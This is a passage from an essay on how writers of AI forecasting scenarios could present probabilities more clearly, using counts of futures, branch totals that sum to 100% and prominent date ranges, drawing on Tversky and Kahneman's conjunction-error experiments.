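The 50 in the last row shows that the question about inspectors deserves attention, though an official who saw only the 5 beside it might ignore everything after 2029. Authors can identify the steps that matter by changing one detail at a time and checking whether their recommendation changes. For example, renaming the leading company would not affect a recommendation to inspect data centres, but inspections would achieve much less if dangerous AI could run on a few laptops.

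The table counts futures because people make fewer errors with counts. In another version of their heart attack experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The answer to the second question cannot be higher, but 65 percent of students made it higher. Two small changes to the questions helped:

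| How the researchers asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

People reviewing a scenario could likewise estimate how many futures contain a takeoff in 2028, and how many contain a treaty, before estimating how many contain both. This may work less well for AI, since possible futures are harder to picture and count than men in a survey. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success correcting the same error when the question was about one woman's job and political activities.

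Authors can also make the probabilities of the branches add up to 100%. For example, governments might agree on limits in 15 futures out of 100, try and fail in 25, and never try in 45. The remaining 15 would be for events the authors have not thought of, which also reminds readers that the branches don't cover everything. Because the total is fixed, anyone who raises the probability of one branch has to lower that of another, which Tetlock's experts stopped doing.

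These numbers will help only if people see them. The AI Futures Project put its caveats in footnotes, expandable boxes and the corner of a website, but many people remembered only the year in the title. Authors who are unsure of a date could leave it out of the title and put the range in the first sentence, where journalists are most likely to copy it. They could also start each part of the story by naming the decision it is meant to inform. An official deciding whether to order inspection equipment would then know which few pages to read closely and which to treat as background.
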